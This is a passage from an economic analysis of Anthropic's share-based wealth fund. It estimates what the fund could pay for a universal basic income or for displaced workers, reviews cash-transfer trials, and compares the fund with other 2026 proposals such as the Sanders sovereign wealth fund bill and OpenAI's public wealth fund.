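The seven companies are Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the first six companies' market values after Anthropic's first day of trading. For OpenAI, the calculation uses $1.25 trillion, its latest target for a private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The seven are worth about $18 trillion in total. At a 4% draw rate, a fund that owned all of them outright could pay for less than a quarter of the UBI.

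The second row is also less realistic than it looks, because most of that stock is outside the Fund. Anthropic could use it for a UBI only if the founders and employees, or the charities they chose, agreed.

Cutting the payment to $100 a month would reduce the cost to $324 billion a year, which would still require a fund of about $8 trillion. Excluding people over 64, most of whom receive Social Security, would save less. The age figures in the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) show 205 million people between 18 and 64, and paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $2.5 trillion a year.

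Anthropic did not limit direct distributions to the United States. Shared among the world's 8.3 billion people, $4.4 billion a year would give each person 53 cents a year. But the same money would give 12 million very poor people a dollar a day, which would substantially increase their incomes.

### What would a UBI cost after taxes?

The $3.24 trillion is a gross cost, meaning the total of all the payments. A government could recover much of that money through taxes, so the net cost would be lower.

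Suppose a government gives each adult $12,000 and introduces a tax of 50 cents on each dollar of other income, until the tax cancels out the payment. Someone with no other income is $12,000 better off. Someone who earns $10,000 pays $5,000 of the new tax and is $7,000 better off. At $24,000, the tax equals the payment, and people who earn more neither gain nor lose. The net cost is the sum of these gains across all adults, which the government has to fund from another source.

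The philosopher Karl Widerquist used this method in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), with payments of $12,000 for each adult and $6,000 for each child. The gross cost was about $3.4 trillion a year, but the net cost was $539 billion. With 2024 incomes, more detailed household data and payments of $16,000 and $8,000, the net cost is $784 billion, or 2.7% of US output.

The Fund's $4.4 billion would cover about 0.6% of that $784 billion. A fund that paid all of it at a 4% draw rate would need nearly $20 trillion, still more than the combined value of the seven companies.

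The net cost is the right comparison only if the government runs the programme, because Anthropic cannot tax people. If the Fund paid every adult itself, it would have to meet the gross cost. It could instead give less to people with higher incomes, but that would be a means test, so the programme would no longer be a UBI.

A government could also save money by letting the UBI replace some existing benefits. The $784 billion figure doesn't include such savings, although it does account for taxing benefits as income. But people who now receive the replaced benefits would gain less from the UBI.

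Other costs could make the estimate too low. Some families would pay the new tax on top of existing ones and keep only about 30 cents of each extra dollar they earned. A lower tax rate would give them more reason to work, but would raise the net cost. The estimate also assumes that people's earnings stay the same. If AI eliminated many jobs, there would be fewer wages to tax, and the net cost would rise toward the gross cost as more people came to depend on the payments.

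AI could also make a UBI easier to afford by making the economy more productive. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) presents a model in which profits from AI pay for a transfer equal to 11% of US output, about the size of the $1,000 UBI. At the public's current share of AI profits, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation to fund this transfer. If the public received a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough. For a transfer of 5% of output, the two thresholds fall to 3.3 and 1.9 times.

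Those results depend on collecting part of the profits from AI across the whole economy, whereas the Fund has about 5% of one company. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect the Fund to pay for a UBI. Its policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for new tax revenue if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, and lists basic income as one possible way to share the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei also suggested paying for a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains.

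### Whom could the Fund pay?

The $4.4 billion that comes to $16 per adult would instead pay about 367,000 people $12,000 a year. This fits Anthropic's phrase "specific populations" much better than "universal". For someone living alone, $12,000 is below the US poverty line, which was about $16,000 in 2024. At $16,000 a year, the Fund could support 275,000 people.

The Fund could choose recipients by place. Wyoming, the least populous state, has about 461,000 adults, and the Fund could pay each of them nearly $800 a month. That would be close to a UBI within one state, though most recipients would not have lost work to AI.

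Choosing by age would be harder, even though the best evidence of harm from AI is for workers in their early twenties. There are 32 million Americans aged 18 to 24, so the Fund could give each only $138 a year. To make a real difference, it would have to pay only a small part of that group, such as people who had trained for an occupation that had almost stopped hiring beginners.

The Fund could also pay people who lose their jobs to AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the next 30 years. In one, AI reduces the number of workers by 2%. In a more extreme one, it reduces the number by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital (assets such as shares, machines and buildings). The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are.

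About 163 million Americans have jobs, so the two scenarios mean roughly 3.3 million and 9.8 million fewer workers. The table compares the cost of paying that many people $12,000 a year each with what the Fund could spend.

| Fall in the number of workers | Yearly cost | Share the Fund could pay in December 2026 | Share it could pay at $10 trillion, compound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $39 billion | 11% | All of it |
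| 6% | $117 billion | 4% | 51% |

The figures in the last column are far from assured, but they show that the Fund could one day support a large share of displaced workers, though never the whole population.

Someone would have to decide who qualified. A call-centre worker might lose a job because of AI, a recession or a badly run employer, and often nobody could be sure which. The Fund could avoid having to determine the cause by paying everyone laid off from certain occupations, but it would then also pay people who had lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

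*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives an economic reason to pay displaced workers in particular. In its model, a company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but the workers then spend less, which reduces sales at every company. Because most of the lost sales fall on other companies, each company automates too much. A UBI pays everyone the same amount, employed or not, so a layoff still reduces spending by just as much. Wage insurance or severance pay makes that drop smaller by replacing part of the worker's lost income.

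### Would AI shares pay off when workers need help?

AI shares might protect workers much as home insurance protects homeowners, since the shares should be worth most if AI replaces a lot of human work. An investment that gains value when its owner loses money elsewhere is called a hedge.

ifeng's *Anthropic官宣：要捐3200亿分给普通人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports a scenario from Anthropic in which very fast AI progress raises US output to $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. Labour's share of output falls from about 60% to 45.2%. Workers as a group would then receive about $20 trillion with or without AI, and nearly all of the extra $11 trillion would go to owners of capital. The $1,000 UBI would cost about 30% of that gain.

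*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how such a change could affect share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface, and AI agents generated the rest of the paper. In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI stocks rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while dividends on other stocks rise by 20%.

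If Anthropic's shares also rose to 3.2 times their price in December, the Fund could pay $12,000 a year to about 1.2 million people instead of 367,000. The payments could increase automatically if the Fund promised recipients a fixed percentage of its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar advantage of "universal basic capital", in which people receive a share of the income from capital instead of a set amount of cash, so their payments grow as the economy accumulates more capital.

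The hedge is imperfect even for someone who owns every listed AI stock. Chen pointed out that much of the gain may go to founders, private companies and companies that don't exist yet. The Fund is more exposed because it holds shares in only one company, which could lose to competitors even as AI replaced workers. And if layoffs reduced consumer spending, Anthropic's business customers might have less to spend on Claude.

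If the Fund diversified by selling its Anthropic shares and buying government bonds, it would be safer from a fall in the stock market but would lose the hedge. Buying shares in other AI companies, and in businesses likely to save the most on wages, would keep much of the hedge while making the Fund less dependent on Anthropic.

Investors may already be paying extra for this kind of protection. In Chen's model, a 1% chance of such an advance in each period makes AI stocks about twice as expensive as other stocks, relative to their dividends. The higher price hurts a worker who has to buy the shares, but not the Fund, which receives them free and can sell some at that price.

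The Fund also has to sell shares to raise cash when people need help. Raising enough for normal spending shouldn't be difficult. At $120 a share, raising $4.4 billion a year would take about 37 million shares, or 3% of the number sold in the IPO. But if many people lost their jobs within a few months, the Fund might want to sell a quarter of its holding quickly, and sales that large could lower the price it received.

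The problem would be worse if several companies had similar funds. If all seven companies' funds tried to sell their 5% stakes at once, they would need buyers for $913 billion of stock, more than seven times what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. Selling gradually would get a better price, but displaced workers would have to wait for the money. The Fund could prepare by selling some shares in advance and keeping a year or two of planned payments in cash.

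## What have cash payment programmes shown?

No country has given everyone a permanent income large enough to live on. Laidlaw wrote that UBI has "never actually been implemented before", which is correct under Laidlaw's definition, where payments must cover the cost of living. But the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association of researchers and campaigners, sets no minimum amount. The definition on its website, beside Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), requires only regular, unconditional cash for each individual. By that definition, Alaska has had a small UBI since 1982.

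### The nearest cases

| Programme | Recipients | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents, including children | $1,200 in 2026 | Yearly since 1982 |
| Iran's cash transfers | More than 70 million people | 28% of the median income per person | Monthly from the winter of 2010–11 |
| GiveDirectly's payments in Kenya | All adults in 44 villages | About $23 a month | 12 years from 2018 |

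Alaska's dividend comes from a state investment fund. People who have lived in the state for at least a year can apply, including refugees and permanent residents from abroad, though some people with criminal convictions cannot. The 2026 payment was a $1,000 dividend plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The $1,200 total is a tenth of what a UBI of $1,000 a month would pay in a year.

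Iran's payments were much larger relative to people's incomes. *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) explained that the government introduced them to compensate people for the sudden removal of energy subsidies. IGC's *Do cash transfers make poor work less* said the programme "came very close to qualifying as UBI". However, the money went into family accounts, not to individuals. The government also left the amount unchanged for years while prices rose quickly, and later excluded some better-off households.

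The payments in Kenya are enough for basic food and are promised for 12 years. But they reach only a few thousand people, and anyone who moved into the villages after enrolment gets nothing.

### How Alaska turns assets into a yearly payment

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. The fund invests in many kinds of assets, so the dividend depends much more on investment returns than on the current oil price. Anthropic's Fund, by contrast, will start with shares in one company.

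Legislators set the first dividend, in 1982, at a round $1,000, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). From 1983 to 2015, the state followed a formula in law, which the archived reference page *Alaska Permanent Fund* sets out:

- Add up the fund's income over five years.
- Take 21% of the total and halve it.
- Subtract the programme's costs and other obligations.
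- Divide the rest equally among the eligible applicants.

Before deductions, the dividend is 10.5% of five years' income, or slightly more than half of an average year's. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) mistakenly describes it as about 10% of the average returns, which would make it only a fifth as large.

The dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of its funding to avoid drawing more from the state's savings, and the payment was $1,022. Politicians have decided the amount every year since.

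A 2018 law limited how much Alaska could withdraw from its Permanent Fund but left the dividend formula unchanged (Bailey, *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*, 2018). The state can now withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years. *Understanding the Fund*, published by APFC, the state corporation that manages the fund, gives an average of $79.9 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. The state can therefore withdraw $4.0 billion, which has to cover both dividends and public services. These withdrawals provide more than 66% of the state's general revenue, according to APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

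Dividends of $1,000 for nearly 600,000 people cost about $600 million, or 15% of the $4.0 billion withdrawal. The dividend formula is still in law, and Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, estimated that it would have paid about $3,900 each. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends, but the estimate shows why legislators ignore the formula, since following it would cost about $2.3 billion, well over half of the withdrawal.

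Even the smaller dividend may not last. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending it with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026). The final payment would equal about eight years of dividends at the 2026 level.

State law couldn't protect Alaska's formula, so a published formula alone wouldn't protect people who relied on payments from Anthropic's Fund.

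Alaska's five-year average could still be useful to the Fund. Suppose a fund has been worth $100 billion for several years, then falls to $50 billion and stays there. If it spends 5% of its current value each year, its annual payments immediately fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If it spends 5% of its average value over five years, they fall to $4.5 billion in the first year and reach $2.5 billion only in the fifth. The slower decline gives recipients time to adjust, but the fund must sell more of its assets while prices are low.

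Alaska's fund was worth $84.7 billion in fiscal 2025, somewhat less than Anthropic's Fund was worth at the early December share price. Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because so few people share the fund.

### Do people work less?

The dividend doesn't seem to have reduced employment in Alaska. Nearly every Alaskan receives it, so Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted average of other states, giving the most weight to those that had most resembled Alaska before 1982. Alaska's employment rate after the dividend began was 0.1 percentage points above that average, effectively no difference. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 points higher.

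Based on research on lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu expected the extra income alone to reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. They suggested that spending of the dividend had created jobs, offsetting much of the reduction. This is plausible, but the comparison is uncertain because Alaska's economy is unusual. The dividend is also too small to show how people would respond to an income they could live on.

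Three randomised trials tested larger or longer-lasting payments:

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| Recipients | 1,000 people | 122 people | About 5,000 people in 44 villages |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people paid $50 a month | 1,580 people paid nothing | 100 villages without payments |
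| Who took part | People aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes | People aged 21 to 40 living alone, with middling incomes | All adults in the chosen villages |

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the study in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, helped pay for it because he thought AI might make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

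The payments raised the average household's income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) reported that labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. For every $1,000 a household received, its other income fell by about $290, leaving it about $710 better off.

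These effects are larger than the estimates people often quote. OpenResearch's page *NBER Working Paper* still gives an earlier estimate, a fall of 2.0 percentage points in participation. On either estimate, most recipients did not give up work. As the pandemic eased, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*.

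Recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although some supporters of basic income hope it will let people wait for a better job. The researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients' periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months. Younger recipients may have studied more, but the evidence was weak.

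Results from other US trials vary widely, partly because many were small. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 pilots for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the average effect was a 0.8 percentage point rise in employment. Across the four of these with at least 500 recipients, it was a 3.2 percentage point fall.

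Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. If about half the people in a trial that size have jobs, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 11 percentage points in the employment rate, in either direction. Many trials also lost track of participants. The largest, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its original sample, while 96% of participants in the OpenResearch trial answered the final survey. The four large trials, and OpenResearch's in particular, are therefore better evidence than the average of all 30.

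The German trial ran from June 2021 to May 2024. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment and a small shift to part-time work that could be due to chance. Recipients were slightly more likely to enrol in training or education. The main comparison used 107 of the 122 recipients, according to an AFP report in Sinar Daily, *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. If nine in ten people in each group had jobs, a simple comparison of groups that size could miss a difference of up to about six percentage points. The German result is therefore compatible with the fall in Texas and Illinois.

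Frankfurt School reported that participants in the German study had net incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, so the payment raised their incomes by 46% to 109%. The study's leader, Jürgen Schupp, said in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* that the researchers left out pensioners and high earners because the money was less likely to change their behaviour. Leaving them out makes sense in a small trial, but it means the results don't show what a payment to everyone would do.

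### Spending, health and wellbeing

In a trial in Texas and Illinois, recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. They were happier in the first year, but by the second year their wellbeing had returned to the comparison group's level. Corinth and Mayhew noted that the trial found few significant effects on health.

*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that German recipients reported better mental health and greater satisfaction with life. They gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, relatives or friends. It isn't clear why wellbeing improved more in Germany than in the US trial. The German recipients lived alone and didn't have to share the payment with a household, while the average household in the US trial had three people. The first year of the US trial also fell during the pandemic, when many people needed extra money most.

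The effects in Kenya were much larger. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of villagers after about two years of payments. In the villages promised payments for 12 years, there were 25% more businesses outside farming, and their combined revenue after costs had nearly doubled. People did less paid work for others and more work in their own businesses, so total working hours did not change. Household consumption rose by 5%, with food making up almost all of the increase, and fewer people reported depression. Two of the paper's five authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

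Later research on other GiveDirectly programmes in Kenya is also encouraging. TIME (2026) described a working paper from late 2025 that found a 48% fall in infant mortality among households that received cash. A trial six times larger is under way in Malawi. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (June 2026) reported early, unpublished results showing that recipients were still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. But the same article described a programme in Uganda in which recipients' extra earnings had largely faded after nine years, then reappeared among men during the pandemic.

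Iran's payments do not seem to have discouraged work either. Since nearly everyone received the same amount, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared households by how large a share of their income the payments made up. They found no fall in working hours or participation, and some increase among women and self-employed men, according to the abstract quoted in Phenomenal World's *Compensation Treatment*. Poor households ate more food rich in protein and vitamins, according to research presented at the Economic Research Forum.

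Cash probably achieves more in poor countries because people there lack basic things that small sums can buy. Before the Kenyan study, 85% of households had gone hungry at least once in the previous year, and only 13% had a bank account. A few hundred dollars could stock a shop that the owner had no other way to finance, and the shop had customers because everyone else in the village also received money. Cash can also save lives by covering pregnant women's fares to a hospital.

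In Texas, $1,000 a month pays for rent, food and some free time, but few people can use it to start a business that replaces a salary. Most recipients also had access to schools, hospitals and credit before the trial, even if they struggled to pay for them. More leisure benefits the people who choose it, but it doesn't help pay for the programme, whereas higher earnings in Kenya might.

This suggests that the Fund faces a choice between doing more good per dollar abroad and helping the workers Anthropic emphasised in its announcement, many of whom live in rich countries.

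### Would the results hold for a permanent, national payment?

One thousand recipients spread across 19 counties are too few to noticeably change prices or wages, but a payment to everyone could. If all the tenants in a city had $1,000 more a month and builders added no homes, landlords could take part of the money by raising rents. The Fund couldn't cause this nationally with about $4 billion a year, but it might if it paid everyone in one small state.

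The Kenyan study offers some evidence about effects on local wages and prices because whole villages received money. Wages in farming and construction rose, probably because villagers had left paid work for their own businesses. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in prices, but their measurements were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. Shops there could also meet extra demand by bringing in goods from nearby towns, whereas the supply of housing is harder to increase.

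Donors paid for much of this research, so participants received the benefits without the taxes that would pay for a national UBI. A tax on earnings would give people another reason to work less. Iran's programme is not evidence about that effect, because higher energy prices helped to pay for its transfers.

People may also respond differently to a permanent income. Few would give up a career for a payment that ends in three years, but some might if it lasted for life. In Texas and Illinois, the reduction in earnings grew during the trial.

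The Kenyan programme directly tested whether expecting future payments matters. Besides the 44 villages with 12-year payments, 80 villages received the same payments for only two years, and 71 received about $500 per adult almost all at once. By the time of the survey, all three groups had received similar amounts. The two-year payments led to fewer new businesses than the 12-year payments, which suggests that people invested more when they expected the money to continue. The single large payment led to at least as many new businesses as the 12-year payments but improved mental health less.

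A short trial could therefore underestimate both how much people would invest and how many would stop working. The Kenyan payments are expected to continue until 2030, but even these are temporary.

None of these studies took place in a labour market where AI had removed a large share of jobs. In Texas and Illinois, employment was rising as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and people who worked less usually had some choice about it. If there were far fewer jobs than people who wanted them, one person's decision to stop working might open a place for someone else, and the effect on total employment would then be much smaller than the trials suggest. Recipients who had lost careers they wanted might also have worse wellbeing than people who chose to work less. The long trials in Anthropic's research agenda could show how people manage without work, but not how they manage when many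 people around them have lost their jobs too.

### Paying only displaced workers

Paying everyone would avoid the problems of deciding who had lost a job to AI. Banerjee and colleagues noted that applying for aid takes time and is sometimes demeaning, which discourages some of those who need it most. Officials also make mistakes about who qualifies.

Even a fairly accurate test of whether AI caused a layoff could misdirect much of the money. Suppose AI causes 100 out of 1,000 layoffs, and officials identify the cause correctly 90% of the time. They approve 90 of the 100 workers displaced by AI, but also 90 of the other 900. Half the payments then go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, while 10 people displaced by AI get nothing.

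The trials also give little reason to expect cash alone to help displaced workers find good jobs. Cash would help them pay their bills, but recipients in Texas and Illinois applied for fewer jobs and did not end up in better ones. If the Fund wants to get people back into work, it would probably also need to pay for training or job placement, and test whether those services help.

Ending the payments when someone finds a job would make returning to work less attractive. A former call-centre worker receiving $1,000 a month who is offered a job at $2,500 would gain only $1,500 by taking it. In four experiments between 1968 and 1980, the US government tested payments that fell as earnings rose. Vivalt and colleagues noted that participants systematically misreported their incomes.

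The Fund could avoid that problem by paying each displaced worker for a fixed period, whether or not they found work. Some of the money would go to people who were earning again, but recipients would have no reason to turn down a job or hide one.

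## How does the Fund compare with plans to tax AI companies or give the public a stake?

The Fund is one of several plans from 2026 for sharing the wealth that AI companies create. Most of the others would raise far more money, through taxes or a national fund. But Anthropic has already set shares aside, while the rest are still proposals or promises.

### Two earlier formulas

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's profit as a share of world output. As with income tax, a higher rate would apply to each further slice of profit:

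| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, about a tenth of the profit.

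World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing under the Clause on its first $120 billion of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is running at about $10 billion. The Fund's 5% stake, by contrast, has value at any level of profit. The Clause would take more than 5% of a company's profit only if the company made over $1.5 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever made.

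O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign because the promise would cost little at the time. They estimated that a company with a 1% chance in 2019 of earning the $5 trillion would face an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They discounted future payments at about 10% a year. At exactly 10%, the cost comes to about $1 billion, so they probably used a slightly higher rate. Either figure is small beside the Fund. Anthropic announced it when private investors already valued the company at nearly $1 trillion, too late for such a promise to cost so little.

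OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a compulsory plan in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax, in shares, of 2.5% of their market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. A national fund would distribute the shares and money to every adult citizen.

Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. He assumed that US companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, worth about $30 trillion, would both double in value, to a total of $160 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that total would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 per adult. Altman lowered the figure because the tax would make companies and land less valuable.

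That is more than the UBI of $1,000 a month. Altman's plan would raise so much because it covers all large companies and all private land, and companies would pay every year. After two years, a company would have handed over about 5% of its shares, as much as Anthropic has set aside for the Fund, and after ten years about 22%.

### Amodei's taxes

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for progressive taxes, either on everyone or on the unusually large profits of AI companies like his own, according to Fortune (2026). He told billionaires who might object that without a well-designed tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

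In June, Anthropic's chief executive suggested what the government might do with the money. His proposals depend on how badly AI affects employment. If it displaces some workers, he would have the government pay employers to avoid layoffs and give workers wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. A worker whose salary fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $15,000 a year. At a draw rate of 4%, the Fund could pay that amount to about 290,000 people.

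Amodei's UBI is meant for a large and permanent fall in demand for workers. He would pay for it by taxing AI companies or capital gains, the profits people make when they sell investments. He also mentioned "universal capital accounts", in which everyone would own some investments.

The policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay links these measures to the unemployment rate. It recommends retraining and wage insurance at around 5%, prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance at 10%, and includes basic income only under "unprecedented" unemployment. Huamani noted that the rate was 4.3% in June, so even the mildest scenario had not arrived.

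Neither Amodei nor the framework's summary gives a tax rate. By a rough calculation, a 20% tax on Anthropic's current profit would raise about $2 billion a year, less than half of what the Fund could spend. Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon together make more than $400 billion a year in profit, so each extra 10 percentage points of tax on those profits would raise at least $40 billion, around nine times the Fund's yearly spending. That would cover about 5% of the net cost of a UBI, using the $784 billion estimate.

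A higher capital gains tax would miss much of the wealth in AI companies. The United States taxes these gains only when people sell, and people who give shares to charity generally owe nothing on the increase in value. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth by donating shares, the tax would apply only to what they sold from the rest.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

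In a paper in April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would get part of its starting money from AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. The paper also covered taxes on automated labour and a safety net that would expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI presented these ideas as a starting point for debate, describing them as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

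By June, the idea had become a voluntary donation of shares. Fortune (2026) reported that industry sources expected it to be between 1% and 5% of each company. It added that the government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the stock. In July, AInauten's *OpenAI proposed donating 5% of its equity* (2026) reported that Altman had offered 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other large AI companies give similar stakes. The talks were preliminary, and by early December no federal fund existed to receive the shares.

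At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Drawing 4% of that each year would pay each US resident about $7 a year. The stake is also much less than Altman asked for in 2021, when he wanted the law to require companies to pay 2.5% of their value every year.

Altman's offer and the Fund would take the same percentage of each company's stock. Under Altman's offer, a public body would own OpenAI's shares and every citizen would have a claim on the returns, whereas Anthropic keeps ownership of the Fund and can choose whom to pay.

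### Sanders's 50% tax

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of every large AI company. He introduced a bill, S. 4825, on 18 June (U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026)).

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and other hardware they use, or advanced robotics. The company would have to create enough new shares for the government to own 50% of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an existing 10% stake would shrink to 5%. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, according to a summary of the bill.

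Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company to give the government more stock whenever it issued new shares, including to staff. Anthropic has promised its employees up to 2.85 billion shares. As employees received them, Anthropic would have to give the government the same number.

The government would also receive half of each class of stock, regardless of a company's charter. Read literally, this would give it as many Class T shares as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds, and a Class F share equal to the one the founders hold. The Trust could no longer elect directors without the government's agreement, and the founders would lose control of the general vote.

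A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the AI companies. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Their representatives on company boards could pursue those goals even at the expense of other shareholders.

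Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since a 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each resident. But the estimate uses June's share prices, and investors might pay much less for companies in which the government held half the votes and had goals other than profit.

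It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year and says that payments do not require the commission to sell shares. If the commission sold none, it would depend on dividends. To pay a 5% dividend at its early December value, Anthropic would have to distribute about $109 billion a year to all its shareholders, but its annualized revenue is only $68 billion. The commission would therefore have to sell stock every year, and the public's stake would gradually fall below half.

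Sanders's office also says that AI companies "would bear the losses, not the federal government" if they lost value. This is misleading, because the government would own half of each company, so the public would bear half of any fall in value and receive smaller payments. The government would not lose money it had spent, since it would get the shares for nothing.

The bill cites Anthropic as a supporter of such funds, but Anthropic's own framework lists "sovereign wealth models" only as one possible response to unprecedented unemployment.

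Critics quoted by The Center Square, a US news service, said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To discourage companies from leaving, the bill would tax any that move overseas but keep their management in the United States or mostly the same shareholders, but it could not stop entrepreneurs from starting their next company in another country.

Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans were in power. Unless it is enacted first, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders can reintroduce it.

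### Trump's and Musk's ideas

President Trump has supported the general idea of sharing AI companies' wealth. In June he spoke of companies "giving back" and predicted that "the public will become very rich", Huamani reported. He did not mention an amount, and it was not clear whether he meant cash, shares or something else.

If seven large AI companies each gave the public a 5% stake, a gift on the scale that OpenAI has discussed, the combined $913 billion would come to a single payment of roughly $2,700 per resident.

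Elon Musk's promise of a SpaceX share for every American child is smaller but more specific. He made it on 19 October, the day after Anthropic announced the Fund, and said he would give the shares from his own holding in 2027. *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) valued the gift at nearly $11 billion. There are about 72 million Americans under 18, so each child's share would be worth around $150. If the share price rose by 10% a year, a newborn's share would be worth about $830 at age 18.

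Musk would pay for the shares himself, whereas all of Anthropic's shareholders pay for the Fund. Burleigh (2026) noted in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares* that Musk has also questioned whether money will matter in the future. In the meantime, Musk has called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" from the federal government, a phrase that Sanders quotes in his bill.

Delivering the shares could be difficult. The obvious place for them would be Trump accounts, the investment accounts the government has created for children, but these can hold only index funds, which spread money across many companies. Anthropic's framework proposes changing the rules on such accounts so people could own a stake in AI companies.

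### How the plans compare

The table leaves out Trump's idea because he gave no details. The yearly amounts for the Fund and OpenAI's plan assume a 4% draw rate.

| Plan | Who pays | Compulsory? | Who chooses the recipients | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | No | Anthropic | $109 billion, or $13 per resident a year |
| Windfall Clause | Companies with enormous profits | Only for companies that sign | Undecided | Nothing at Anthropic's current profits |
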